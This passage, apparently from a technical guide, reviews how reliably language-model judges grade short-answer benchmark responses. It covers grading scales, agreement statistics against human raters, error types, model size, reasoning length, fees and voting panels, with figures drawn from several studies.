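A numerical scale allows finer distinctions than a partial label, but it adds more boundaries to disagree about. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked 12 graduate students and six models to score 150 items on three scales. They compared the students' average scores with the models' using the intraclass correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores match, with 1 being a perfect match. The correlation was 0.853 on the 0 to 5 scale, 0.805 on the 0 to 10 scale, and 0.840 on the 0 to 100 scale.

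The 0-to-5 scale did not work best for every model. Mistral 7B, the only small model in the study, scored 0.596, 0.592 and 0.643 on the three scales, so it was closest to the students on the longest one. On open-ended questions from the MT-Bench benchmark, its scores for the same answers were also inconsistent across the three scales, with an intraclass correlation of only 0.479. The correlation was 0.939 on a task about whether two sentences mean the same thing, which is closer to comparing short answers.

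These results offer little reason to replace binary labels on short-answer benchmarks. Li, Zhao and colleagues didn't test a binary scale or give the judges reference answers. They also allowed fractions on every scale, so judges could make equally fine distinctions on the 0-to-5 scale and the others. The judges tended to disagree most with the students when the score depended on one specific detail, such as a single factual claim, as it nearly always does on a short-answer benchmark.

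Another option is to keep two labels but record the probability the judge assigns to each. If the model gives CORRECT a probability of 0.55 and WRONG 0.45, the binary score is 1, while the soft score is 0.55. If these probabilities were accurate, their average would estimate the share of right responses, and evaluators could send the responses with probabilities nearest 0.5 to a person. The method is less useful if the judge writes an explanation before giving the label, since the explanation may already have determined the label.

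The probabilities need checking before anyone uses them this way. Moon tested a related signal, the probability a model gives to its own answer being correct when it has no reference answer. These values could serve as probabilities only after they were recalibrated against labelled responses, and recalibration on one set of questions did not transfer reliably to another. At a threshold of 75%, the recalibrated values led to worse decisions than the prompt that offered "I abstain". A judge with a reference answer has an easier task and may do better, but its probabilities would need the same test.

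Even an accurate probability measures the judge's uncertainty, not how much of an answer is right. A soft score of 0.5 could result from certainty that "Malia." is half of the reference answer, or from uncertainty about whether "07/05/2023" is completely right or completely wrong.

### Why evaluators keep two labels

Binary labels have practical advantages. Their average is the share of responses accepted, whereas a partial label needs a weight before it can be averaged. If 60 responses are correct, 20 partly correct and 20 wrong, the score is 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on whether a partly correct response earns no points, half a point or a full point.

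Binary verdicts are also easier for people to check. An annotator has only one boundary to apply, and the check by Shi and colleagues suggests that much of the disagreement arises at the boundary between full and partial credit. Correcting a score for the judge's mistakes is simpler too, because a binary judge has only two error rates, false acceptance and false rejection. Three labels can be confused in six ways and four labels in twelve, and a sample of 200 hand-marked responses might contain only a few examples of some of these errors.

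Narrower questions, like those that Wei and colleagues required for dates, also leave fewer responses that are neither fully correct nor fully wrong. When the answer is a list, an evaluator can ask for a separate binary verdict on each item, so that the response "Malia." earns one point out of two.

The judge can return more labels than the final score uses, and a script can then merge them by a published rule. The rule treats every partly correct answer the same way and keeps refusals separate from false answers. If the evaluator also publishes the count for each label, readers can apply their own penalty for wrong answers.

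## How closely judges agree with human raters

An evaluator checks a binary judge by having people and the judge each mark the same sample of responses as right or wrong, then counting the matches. The reliability of that count depends on who the human raters were, how many responses the sample contains and which systems wrote them.

### Thirteen graders on the same trivia answers

*Judging the Judges* is still a useful starting point because it compared many judges on the same responses, although its models date from 2024 or earlier. Nine models answered 400 questions from TriviaQA, a dataset of trivia questions with lists of accepted answers. The nine were Llama 2 in three sizes, each as a base and a chat model, two versions of Mistral 7B, and GPT-4 Turbo. Eleven language models, from Gemma 2B up to GPT-4 Turbo, then graded the 3,600 responses, and each had to reply with one word, "correct"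 or "incorrect". The paper also graded the responses by exact match and substring match.

The researchers chose trivia because people seldom disagree about it. Three people marked 1,200 responses, and on average each matched the majority verdict 98.5% of the time. This figure is slightly inflated because each rater's own vote counts towards the majority, but the researchers considered it high enough to rely on one rater per response for everything else.

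They measured agreement with Scott's pi, which has the same formula as Cohen's kappa except for the chance term. Kappa uses the judge's and the rater's own rates of saying "correct". Pi averages the two rates into one, m, and assumes that both graders share it:

chance agreement = m² + (1 − m)²

For the invented judge in the first section, which accepted 65 of 100 responses when 60 were right, m is 0.625 and chance agreement is 0.531. With 89% agreement, pi is 0.765 and kappa is 0.766, so the choice between them hardly matters. It matters when the two acceptance rates are far apart. Suppose 50 of 100 responses are right and a judge accepts 90, including all 50 right ones. Judge and rater agree on 60 responses. Chance agreement is 50% for kappa and 58% for pi, so kappa is 0.20 and pi is 0.05. Kappa takes the judge's high acceptance rate as given, whereas pi counts its difference from the rater's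 rate as disagreement. An earlier version of the study used kappa, but the researchers switched to pi because a difference in acceptance rates is part of what they wanted to detect.

The table shows six of the judges and substring match. The error is the judge's score minus the human score, given as a range from the lowest to the highest value across the nine answering models. Spearman's rank correlation compares the judge's ranking of the models with the human ranking, and 1 means the rankings are identical.

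| Judge | Scott's pi | Error in score (points) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 0.88 | +1.0 to +7.5 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | −4.3 to +2.5 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.77 | −2.5 to +14.0 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | +4.8 to +18.3 | 0.98 |
| Substring match | 0.64 | −21.5 to −10.3 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.59 | +5.8 to +26.3 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.26 | −15.5 to +17.3 | 0.71 |

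The human raters reached 0.96 on the same scale, so even the best judges scored 0.08 lower than people on an easy task. Plain percentage agreement hid most of the differences. Llama-3 8B, for example, agreed with people well over 80% of the time but still overstated one model's score by 26 points.

### How a judge with 90% agreement can be 14 points out

If a judge agrees with human raters on 90% of one model's responses, its score for that model is off by at most 10 points. The error in a raw score is the difference between the number of false acceptances and false rejections, while the number of disagreements is their sum, so the error can't exceed the disagreement. According to the study, judges with more than 90% agreement could still misstate a score by more than 10 points, but this is impossible for a single answering model.

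A judge's error rate on one answering model can be higher than its average, because the agreement figure covers nine models. Llama-3.1 8B's pi corresponds to an average agreement of about 90%, and it scored eight of the nine models within 4.3 points of the human score. But it gave the chat version of Llama-2 13B a score of 70.5%, while human raters gave it 56.5%, so at least 14% of its verdicts on that model were wrong.

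Other judges overrated the same model. Llama-3 70B scored it 7.5 points too high and Llama-3.1 70B 8.3 points too high, although the study reports errors of up to 5 points for its best judges. Exact match accepted only one of the model's 400 responses, so the model probably wrapped its answers in extra text. A judge that looks accurate on average can therefore give a distorted score to a system with an unusual style, so an evaluator comparing systems needs to know how closely the judge agrees with human raters on each one.

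### Why poor judges ranked the models well

Substring match and Mistral 7B had mediocre agreement with human raters but ranked the models in nearly the same order as the raters did. Substring match scored every model 10 to 22 points too low, and Mistral 7B scored every model 5 to 18 points too high. Gemma 2B overrated some models and underrated others, which scrambled the order.

The models were also easy to rank. Their scores from human raters ranged from 56% to 91.5%, and many of the gaps were wide enough that a large marking error would not change the order. But three models scored between 71.75% and 72.75%, a difference of only four questions, and a sample of 400 questions is too small to determine their order even with perfect marking. Systems near the top of current leaderboards are often that close.

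The published correlations are averages over five random draws of six models. When calculated from the scores of all nine models, the correlation is 0.98 for substring match, 0.97 for both GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3 70B, and 0.93 for Mistral 7B. Mistral 7B still does well, but it no longer beats Llama-3 70B. It overestimated the score of the chat version of Llama-2 13B by 18 points, which moved that model from eighth place to sixth.

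### Estimating how a judge guesses

The study also estimated leniency with a simple model of how a judge behaves. With probability Pc, the judge applies the criteria and gives the right verdict. Otherwise it guesses, and says "correct" with probability P+ whatever the response. This gives

sensitivity = Pc + (1 − Pc) × P+

specificity = Pc + (1 − Pc) × (1 − P+)

Adding the two lines and rearranging gives both unknowns:

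Pc = sensitivity + specificity − 1

P+ = (1 − specificity) / (1 − Pc)

The hypothetical judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, so it guesses on a quarter of the responses (Pc = 0.75) and marks the response correct in four out of five of those guesses (P+ = 0.80).

A P+ above 0.5 means that a judge leans towards acceptance when it fails to apply the criteria, and nearly all the judges did.

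| Judge | Pc | P+ | Share of wrong responses accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 | 9% |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 12% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.82 | 19% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.70 | 0.87 | 26% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | 34% |

The last column is (1 − Pc) × P+. Llama-2 70B accepted nearly every correct answer but also about a third of the wrong ones, so size alone did not make a judge strict.

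The one apparent exception was JudgeLM 7B, a model trained for judging, with a P+ of 0.19. That estimate is hard to believe, and JudgeLM was probably lenient too. Its P+ and its Pc of 0.68 together imply an average raw score of about 54%, but its actual scores for the nine models average 74.5%, against 69.8% from people. The same calculation for Llama-3 70B gives 72.4%, exactly its actual average.

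### Recent checks

More recent checks come mostly from papers on AI memory. *AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested the memory of agents, systems that work through a task in many steps, such as browsing a website or repairing code. The judge was Qwen3-32B. At least two people marked each of 300 answers by GPT-5.2, and a majority vote settled any disagreements.

| | Raters: right | Raters: wrong | Total |
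|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 190 | 7 | 197 |
| Judge: wrong | 15 | 88 | 103 |
| Total | 205 | 95 | 300 |

Agreement is 278/300, or 92.7%. The judge accepted 65.7% of the answers and the raters 68.3%, which gives

chance agreement = 0.657 × 0.683 + 0.343 × 0.317 ≈ 0.557

kappa = (0.927 − 0.557) / (1 − 0.557) ≈ 0.83

Scott's pi is also 0.83. Zhao and colleagues also compared Qwen3-32B with four other model judges, and it agreed with them on 84.7% to 92.8% of the answers. Those comparisons are weaker evidence than the human marks, because two models can make the same mistake.

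The largest check is in *LazyMem*, where three experts reviewed all 5,068 verdicts that DeepSeek V4 Pro gave in the paper's main comparison and decided by majority. They could see the judge's verdicts, which may have made them more inclined to agree. The *REMem* check covered 100 LoCoMo answers, and its judge used Mem0's prompt. *EverMemOS* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used paid raters from the platform Prolific to check GPT-4o mini on 25 answers from LoCoMo and 25 from LongMemEval.

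In the table, the kappas for the first four rows follow from the published counts and scores.

| Check | Judge | Answers | Raters per answer | Agreement | Kappa | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 300 | 2 or more | 92.7% | 0.83 | 7 | 15 |
| *LazyMem*, LongMemEval | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1,300 | 3 | 97.4% | 0.93 | 16 | 18 |
| *LazyMem*, LoCoMo | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3,768 | 3 | 92.2% | 0.84 | 1 | 293 |
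| *REMem*, LoCoMo | Probably GPT-4.1 mini, the paper's default model | 100 | Not stated | 93.0% | 0.82 | 5 | 2 |
| Hu and colleagues, LoCoMo | GPT-4o mini | 25 | 5 | 98.4% | 0.89 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Hu and colleagues, LongMemEval | GPT-4o mini | 25 | 5 | 99.2% | 0.98 | Not stated | Not stated |

Every kappa is above the 0.80 that *Judge's Verdict* measured between pairs of people. The human figure comes from different material, so this does not show that these judges are better than human raters. Kappa also varies with the share of answers that are right. With Qwen3-32B's error rates in the table, it would be 0.85 if half the answers were right and 0.68 if nine in ten were. It varies with the number of labels too, as it did in the A-TMA check by Shi and colleagues.

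All four teams used the judge to score their own systems, so none was neutral. The two largest checks used big models, so the evidence on small judges in this table covers at most 150 answers.

Judges were too lenient in some checks and too strict in others. In *REMem*, false acceptances outnumbered false rejections and the judge's score was 3 points too high, as one might expect from the lenient Mem0 prompt. Qwen3-32B gave GPT-5.2 a score that was 2.7 points too low. On LoCoMo, almost all of DeepSeek V4 Pro's errors were false rejections, and the experts' corrections raised the scores of the 12 methods by between 4 and 11 points. Such uneven corrections can change a ranking. Before correction, the memory system NanoMemory scored 0.68, compared with 0.66 for simply retrieving the 50 most relevant messages. After correction, NanoMemory scored 0.72 and simple retrieval scored 0.74.

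### Which answers cause the disagreements

The model with Pc and P+ assumes that a judge's lapses are guesses unrelated to the response, but real errors are less random. *Judging the Judges* sorted wrong answers from Llama-2 7B by type and counted how many the two judges below caught. One question asked for the five Tudor monarchs other than Lady Jane Grey.

| Type of error | Example | Caught by GPT-4 Turbo | Caught by Llama-3 70B |
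|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong entity | James I in place of Henry VIII | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| Too many entities | All five, plus James I | 90.1% | 90.1% |
| Too few entities | Only some of the five | 80.0% | 60.0% |
| Under-specified | "Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth", without their numbers | 33.9% | 23.3% |

Both judges nearly always caught wrong names but usually missed a lack of precision. Many people would also accept "Elizabeth", but the raters rejected it because their guidelines told them to reject under-specified answers, such as "December" for "December 20". The standard judge prompt didn't include this rule, so part of the measured disagreement came from different instructions.

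The researchers tried four prompts, from about 45 tokens with no guidelines to 301 tokens with guidelines and examples. As the instructions grew, agreement with human raters rose slightly for GPT-4 Turbo and the two 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, and fell for the other judges, including the small ones. Most of the smaller judges were also more likely to accept a response if the matching answer came early in the list of accepted answers, though Mistral 7B was less affected by the order than the rest.

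The experts who reviewed the verdicts in *LazyMem* found several recurring causes of error:

- The judge rejected a response over wording that did not change the answer, such as "3" against "3 weddings" or "45 minutes" against "45 minutes each way".
- It failed to work out that "last week" or "tomorrow" referred to the date in the reference answer.
- It ignored a right answer because the response also contained a caution such as "no exact date is given".
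- It accepted a response that named the right entity but gave a wrong length of time.

Faulty reference answers may account for some of the 293 false rejections on LoCoMo. The experts could consult the whole conversation, while the judge had only the reference answer to check against. A response that the conversation supported could therefore count as a false rejection even if the judge was right that it didn't match the reference answer. There are 19 faulty reference answers, and 12 methods answered each question, so 228 verdicts are affected.

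In *REMem*, the five false acceptances were incomplete lists and mistakes in reasoning about time, and the two false rejections were valid paraphrases. Incomplete answers and dates therefore cause disagreements in all three studies, even though the judges are years apart. An evaluator can remove some of these disagreements by giving the raters and the judge the same written rules. Agreement then shows whether the judge follows the rules but not whether they are sensible, since raters and a judge who apply the same lenient rule will agree.

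### What a small sample can show

Hu and colleagues report 98.4% agreement for LoCoMo. This fits 123 matches among 125 individual ratings, five for each of 25 answers. It cannot come from 25 verdicts, because 24 matches would be 96% and 25 would be 100%. The sample is still 25 answers, because five people rating the same answer test the judge on only one answer.

Few of those 25 answers can have been wrong. An agreement of 0.984 and a kappa of 0.891 imply a chance agreement of about 0.85, which arises when around 92% of the ratings are "correct". GPT-4o mini therefore had only about two wrong answers that it could have accepted by mistake. The 95% confidence interval for kappa is wide, from 0.74 to 1.00, because the sample is so small. Even a perfect result on 25 answers would prove little, since a judge with an 11% error rate would make no mistakes on them about once in 20 attempts.

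Larger samples narrow the range, but each error rate depends on only part of the sample. The 93 matches in *REMem* put the judge's true agreement between 86% and 97%. Its false acceptance rate is based only on the 29 wrong answers. It accepted five of them, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 8% to 34%. Qwen3-32B accepted seven of 95 wrong answers, which gives a range of 4% to 14%. The ranges overlap, so these checks cannot establish which judge was more lenient. A sample of 100 is enough to identify a judge as bad as Gemma 2B and to show what kinds of answers cause errors, but it is far too small to tell whether a two-point lead between systems is real.

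The number of verdicts can also make a check seem larger than it is. The 5,068 verdicts in *LazyMem* cover only 414 questions. A judge that rejects "3" when the reference answer is "3 weddings" will probably reject it from every system that gives this answer, so its errors cluster by question.

The sample of answers that people mark should include some from weak systems as well as strong ones. Zhao and colleagues checked only answers by GPT-5.2, 68% of which were right, but used the judge, Qwen3-32B, to score memory systems with accuracy as low as 12%. If the judge's error rates are the same for every system, it scores GPT-5.2 too low. A system that was right only 12% of the time would score about 18%, because many more of its answers are wrong and the judge accepts some of them by mistake.

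Checking a judge against more human ratings need not take long. The human marking for the main evaluation in *Judging the Judges* took about 10 hours. Trivia answers are quick to mark. Answers about long conversations take longer when the rater has to look up the evidence, but most teams that publish a benchmark could still mark a few hundred of them.

### Ordinary answers and deliberately wrong ones

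Some tests skip human marking by giving the judge answers whose correctness is known in advance. *Judging the Judges* includes four. In one, every response was a reference answer copied word for word. The other three each used a single type of wrong response, which was "Yes", "Sure" or the question repeated. Most judges marked the repeated question as wrong. Some, notably Llama-2 70B, accepted many of the "Yes" and "Sure" responses, and several rejected some of the copied reference answers. The researchers suggest that a judge given an irrelevant response may grade one of the reference answers by mistake.

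These failures have little bearing on a benchmark score, because hardly any system replies "Sure" when asked who wrote a book. When a system names the wrong author, most judges mark the answer incorrect. Llama-2 70B looks much worse on the artificial answers than on the ordinary ones, where its pi was 0.69.

The same caution applies to the 63% acceptance rate for deliberately vague answers in the LoCoMo audit. The score depends on how often vague answers, wrong dates and incomplete lists occur in ordinary responses. On ordinary LoCoMo answers, the judge in *REMem* accepted 17% of the wrong answers, and DeepSeek V4 Pro accepted one out of nearly 1,300. The three figures are not directly comparable because the judges and prompts differed, but they show that acceptance rates for constructed answers can differ widely from those for ordinary ones.

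A test that uses only wrong answers also cannot detect false rejections, where the judge marks a correct answer wrong. These made up 293 of DeepSeek V4 Pro's 294 errors on LoCoMo, so it would have looked almost flawless on such a test even though it understated every method's score by at least 4 points.

Deliberately wrong answers are most useful for errors that are too rare in ordinary samples to measure. If a strong system gives only two wrong answers in 25, an evaluator can write a hundred more wrong answers of a particular type and see how many the judge accepts. Deliberately wrong answers also show how much a developer could gain by tuning a system to score well with the judge, for example by training it to answer vaguely when it is unsure.

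## Model size, reasoning length and the cost of a verdict

The checks against human raters offer little evidence about small judges, because the largest of these checks used big models. A program can check far more verdicts than people can, if the answers are easy for it to mark. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) used a program to check the verdicts of 16 open models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, each of which judged 64,824 responses per setting.

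### Sixteen small judges on the same responses

Qwen2.5-32B and the weaker Llama-3.1-8B each answered 32,412 questions from eight benchmarks. A program extracted the final answer from every response and compared it with the reference answer, treating different ways of writing the same number or formula as equal. The judges saw the question, the reference answer and the response with its reasoning, and decided whether the final answer was correct. In one setting, a judge could write at most ten tokens and had to reply with a single word. In the other, it could write up to 8,192 tokens and had to explain its decision before giving the verdict.

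Three of the eight benchmarks are mathematical (GSM8K, GSM-Plus and MATH), and the other five are multiple-choice tests of science, common sense and common misconceptions. The judges therefore compared numbers, formulas and option letters. No benchmark contains free-form factual questions, so the judges never had to decide whether "Elizabeth" is precise enough when the correct answer is "Elizabeth I".

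| Judge | Parameters | Accuracy with 10 tokens | Accuracy with 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6B | 67.92% | 76.37% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1B | 43.15% | 65.53% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7B | 84.11% | 85.96% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3B | 79.76% | 81.77% |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8B | 88.22% | 87.61% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4B | 87.56% | 87.81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7B | 77.45% | 86.62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8B | 86.79% | 83.70% |
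| Qwen3-8B | 8B | 88.96% | 87.43% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14B | 89.51% | 87.93% |
| Phi-4 | 14B | 89.55% | 87.17% |

Accuracy rose steeply up to about 4 billion parameters and then levelled off. Phi-4-mini came within 1.4 points of Phi-4, the best judge, with just over a quarter of its parameters. The model family also mattered. With ten tokens, Qwen2.5-7B did worse than Qwen3-1.7B, a newer model a quarter of its size.

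About 68% of the responses were right, judging by the published accuracy of the two answering models, so a judge that accepted every response would have scored about 68%. With ten tokens, Qwen3-0.6B did no better than that and Llama-3.2-1B did much worse. Even the best judges were less reliable than their accuracy suggests. Between 60% and 65% of the top three judges' errors were false acceptances. If Phi-4 was typical of the three, it accepted about a fifth of the wrong responses, and its kappa was about 0.75.

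Some of those errors may come from the program rather than the judges. With 8,192 tokens, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 all scored between 79.2% and 79.7% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage. They all scored between 87.2% and 88.1% on ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions. Laddha and colleagues attribute the low HellaSwag scores to the common sense that the questions demand, but the judges were given the right option. The program may instead have picked out the wrong letter from some long responses, making every good judge look wrong on the same items. If so, the best judges are more accurate than their scores in the table, and the test cannot show which of them is better.

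The models' ranking would not hold for other kinds of judging. When the 16 models rated whole conversations on a five-point scale, Phi-4 came ninth.

### Ten tokens or a full explanation

For most judges, the overall scores in the two settings differ by only a few points because larger changes in opposite directions partly cancel out. The next table gives separate averages for the three mathematical benchmarks and the three general ones (HellaSwag, WinoGrande and TruthfulQA).

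| Judge | Mathematics, 10 tokens | Mathematics, 8,192 tokens | General, 10 tokens | General, 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38.0% | 67.0% | 47.2% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.6% | 94.1% | 74.8% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.9% | 94.4% | 58.7% | 80.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.2% | 92.0% | 83.4% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.4% | 93.8% | 85.8% | 86.8% |
| Phi-4 | 95.9% | 93.3% | 86.5% | 85.8% |

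Thirteen of the 16 models could work in both settings. The other three always reason before they answer and would have used up ten tokens before reaching a verdict. Quick verdicts were more accurate on mathematics for eight of the 13, and long ones were more accurate on general questions for eight of the 13. Qwen3-4B gained 23 points on WinoGrande, where the task is to work out what a pronoun refers to, but its overall scores in the two settings differ by only 0.25 points. This is largely because it lost six points on GSM-Plus, which supplies a third of the responses.

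More reasoning made Qwen2.5-3B a worse judge of mathematics answers, even though the task only requires comparing two numbers. Laddha and colleagues found that the extra errors were concentrated on responses with partly correct reasoning and a wrong final answer. The judge followed the plausible steps and accepted the result, which it has no room to do when it gives a one-word verdict.

The two settings differed in prompt as well as length, and the Qwen3 models used a special reasoning mode only in the longer one. The experiment also did not test any length between 10 and 8,192 tokens, such as the single sentence of explanation in the LoCoMo prompt. For short factual answers, a reasonable guess is that a quick verdict is enough when the judge can compare two names directly, and that some reasoning helps when it has to turn "the day before 8 May 2023" into a date. An evaluator can test this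 by running both versions on the same hand-marked sample.

Small judges also differ in how much an extra instruction changes their accuracy. Laddha and colleagues placed one of six role descriptions before the normal prompt for five of the judges. With a ten-token limit, describing a supportive teacher who should "give partial credit for partially correct reasoning" cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 86.79% to 76.59%, because it began to accept wrong answers with plausible working. Qwen3-14B lost only 0.11 points, and Qwen3-4B gained two. Describing a highly critical academic reviewer did the most damage to Phi-4-mini with an 8,192-token limit, cutting its accuracy from 87.61% to 75.70% as it rejected right answers.

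Qwen3-14B's steadiness is only partly reassuring, because the normal prompt still clearly instructed it to consider only the final answer. In the LoCoMo prompt, the generous wording is part of the task itself, so a judge that follows instructions well might follow that wording too.

### Small and large judges compared directly

*SLMJURY* included no judge above 14 billion parameters, so it cannot show how much a larger one would add. Saparina and Lapata found an average difference of 1.4% between Qwen3 judges of 4 and 235 billion parameters, which suggests that the gain is small. However, this was a preliminary check, and it covered only answers to questions about a passage.

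Chandak and colleagues used harder questions. They removed the answer options from GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, two academic benchmarks, so that models had to write their own answers, and marked 800 responses from four leading models by hand. Qwen3-4B, with its reasoning mode off, agreed with a human marker almost as closely as another human did. For larger DeepSeek and Llama models, disagreement with human markers was within the range found between people. This is better evidence about judging short-answer benchmarks than *SLMJURY* provides, because the answers were free-form and people decided which were right.

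In a smaller check, *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B on sets of five responses, which each model grouped by meaning. The consistency scores based on either model's groupings had a correlation of about 0.80 with two experts' scores. With 100 sets in total, the check could have revealed only a large difference between the models.

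In the largest comparison, the cheap models performed best. Bhandari and Pardos, in *Can Language Models Grade Algebra Worked Solutions?*, had three OpenAI models grade 18,000 worked solutions to 20 college algebra questions. Six older language models had written the solutions, and people had already marked them all. The judge saw the correct answer and the solution, but not the question, and had to reply "True" or "False". In a second version, the judge graded each solution ten times and the majority verdict was used.

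| Judge | Agreement, one call | Agreement, ten votes | Share marked correct, one call (people: 43.97%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.42% | 94.47% | 45.41% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 92.26% | 93.07% | 43.91% |
| GPT-4o | 90.64% | 91.93% | 47.87% |

GPT-4o is the most expensive of the three models and GPT-4.1 nano the cheapest, yet GPT-4o agreed with people least often. This is weaker evidence against large judges than one would expect from 18,000 responses, because there were only 20 questions and two of them account for GPT-4o's last place. GPT-4o agreed with people 67% of the time on question 6 and 75% on question 13, against 93% and 95% for GPT-4.1 nano. On the other 18 questions, GPT-4o was ahead of GPT-4.1 nano by an average of 0.8 points. GPT-4.1 mini's lead over GPT-4o was spread across more questions.

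GPT-4.1 nano's overall score was almost exactly right even though it disagreed with people on 7.7% of responses, because its mistakes cancelled out across questions. On question 16 it marked 15% of responses correct where people marked 31%, and on question 9 it marked 99% correct where people marked 90%. With a different mix of questions, the overall score could have been much less accurate.

Ten votes cost ten times as much as one and raised agreement by only 0.05 to 1.3 points.

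### What a run costs

Commercial providers charge for every token that the judge reads and every token it writes. If an evaluator has N responses and calls the judge k times on each,

cost = N × k × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price).

The input tokens include the instructions, the question, the reference answer and the response. Providers bill a model's hidden reasoning as output, so a judge that returns a one-word verdict may be billed for hundreds of output tokens.

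Laddha and colleagues put the saving from a ten-token verdict at nearly 800-fold. They arrive at this by dividing 10 by 8,192, on the assumption that output makes up almost the whole cost. The prompt is the same length in both cases, though, and its cost matters a great deal when the output is one word. Suppose that the prompt has 500 tokens and that an output token costs four times as much as an input token. Measured in input tokens, the ten-token verdict costs

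500 + 4 × 10 = 540,

and a verdict that uses the full allowance costs

500 + 4 × 8,192 = 33,268.

The ratio is about 62. To reach 800, the prompt would have to be about one token long. And 8,192 is only a limit, which most explanations will not come near:

| Tokens written | Cost in input tokens | Multiple of the ten-token cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 540 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 900 | 1.7 |
| 500 | 2,500 | 4.6 |
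| 2,000 | 8,500 | 15.7 |
| 8,192 | 33,268 | 61.6 |

A one-sentence explanation adds perhaps half to the cost of a verdict, and a long paragraph multiplies it by less than five. With one-word verdicts, nearly all the money goes on the prompt, so cutting unnecessary examples from the instructions saves more than shortening the reply. Long explanations make up a larger share of the cost for an evaluator who runs an open model on their own hardware and pays for computing time, because models read a prompt much faster than they write.

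*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, September 2026) reports the most recent measurements of actual fees, comparing various judges on the same 120 judgments. GPT-4.1 mini cost $0.39 per 1,000 verdicts, while GPT-6 Astra, a large model, cost $12.18 at a low level of reasoning. JEV, a commercial service that returns a label with probabilities and writes no text, cost $0.044. JEV charged $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output, which implies prompts of about 1,050 tokens. A typical short-answer prompt would probably be shorter and cheaper.

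An evaluator who tests ten memory systems on LoCoMo's 1,540 questions and judges every response three times needs 46,200 verdicts. If two people also mark 300 of the responses to check the judge, and each marking takes a minute, their work takes ten hours in total and costs $300 at $30 an hour.

| Judge | Judging fee | Fee plus human check |
|---|---|---|
| JEV | $2 | $302 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $18 | $318 |
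| GPT-6 Astra | $563 | $863 |

GPT-6 Astra's fee is 31 times GPT-4.1 mini's, but using it makes the whole exercise only 2.7 times as expensive. The price difference between the two cheap judges hardly matters, so the evaluator should choose whichever agrees better with the human marks. Avoiding GPT-6 Astra saves $545, which would pay two people to mark another 545 responses and nearly triple the sample.

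The judging fee matters more for a developer who grades every new version of a system, because it recurs with each run, while one human check can cover several runs if the judge, the prompt and the style of the answers stay the same. A million verdicts would cost $390 with GPT-4.1 mini and about $12,200 with GPT-6 Astra.

### Panels of small judges

Another way to spend the money is on several cheap judges that vote. In theory the gain is large. If three judges are each right 89% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right about 97% of the time:

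0.89³ + 3 × 0.89² × 0.11 ≈ 0.966.

Laddha and colleagues tried all ten three-judge panels from their five best judges, and the results ranged from 88.82% to 89.61%. The best panel beat Phi-4 alone by 0.06 percentage points. The judges were mostly wrong about the same responses, and a vote cannot correct a mistake that at least two of the three members share. If the program, rather than the judges, was wrong about some of those responses, no panel could have fixed that either.

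The correlation between the judges' errors, ρ, determines how much a panel is worth. In the formula that Laddha and colleagues use for the variance of the panel's error, K judges are equivalent to

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0, that is K, and if ρ is 1, it is a single judge. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine leading models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one statement follows from another, on items that 100 people had each labelled. The nine were worth about two independent votes, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.44 in the formula above. The best single judge matched or beat the full panel in every condition, and cleverer ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting.

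Debate between judges produced less accurate verdicts than voting. Laddha and colleagues had three judges give verdicts, read each other's reasoning and revise their own verdicts for up to five rounds. In all seven debates with the full token allowance, the result was 0.7 to 3.3 points less accurate than the strongest member alone. When three copies of Qwen3-4B disagreed at the start, the judge that had been right was persuaded by wrong arguments in 35% to 40% of cases.

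*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), the study that made panels popular, had more encouraging results. Its panel combined three models from different companies: Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-3.5 and Command R, an open model with 35 billion parameters. The panel marked answers to factual questions against a reference answer, which is exactly what a short-answer judge does. The table gives each judge's kappa with human raters on three datasets.

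| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three datasets at between a seventh and an eighth of the price. But Claude 3 Haiku alone did almost as well as the panel, and slightly better on HotpotQA, with one call instead of three. Most of the advantage over GPT-4 came from using suitable small judges, and the voting added little.

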